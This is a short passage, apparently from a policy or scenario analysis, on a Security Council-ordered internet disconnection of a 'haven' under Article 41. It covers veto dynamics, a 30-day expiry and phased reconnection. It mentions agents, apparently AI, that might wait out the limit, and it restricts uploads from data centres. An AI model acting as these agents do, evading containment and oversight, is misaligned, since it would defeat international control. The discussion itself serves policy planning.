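An automatic expiry date would guard against a disconnection that continued only because the Security Council could not agree to end it. If the Council ordered a disconnection under Article 41 without an end date, lifting it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. With a 30-day limit, the Council would have to vote to continue it. But the haven's government and the agents might then wait for the limit to expire.

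The coalition would also have to make sure service returned. Companies often keep restrictions after sanctions end, so each order to a carrier should state when it lapses. Reconnecting everything at once would be risky if inspectors had not finished, so the coalition could restore hospitals and households first and data centres last, with strict limits on uploads until the inspections were complete.
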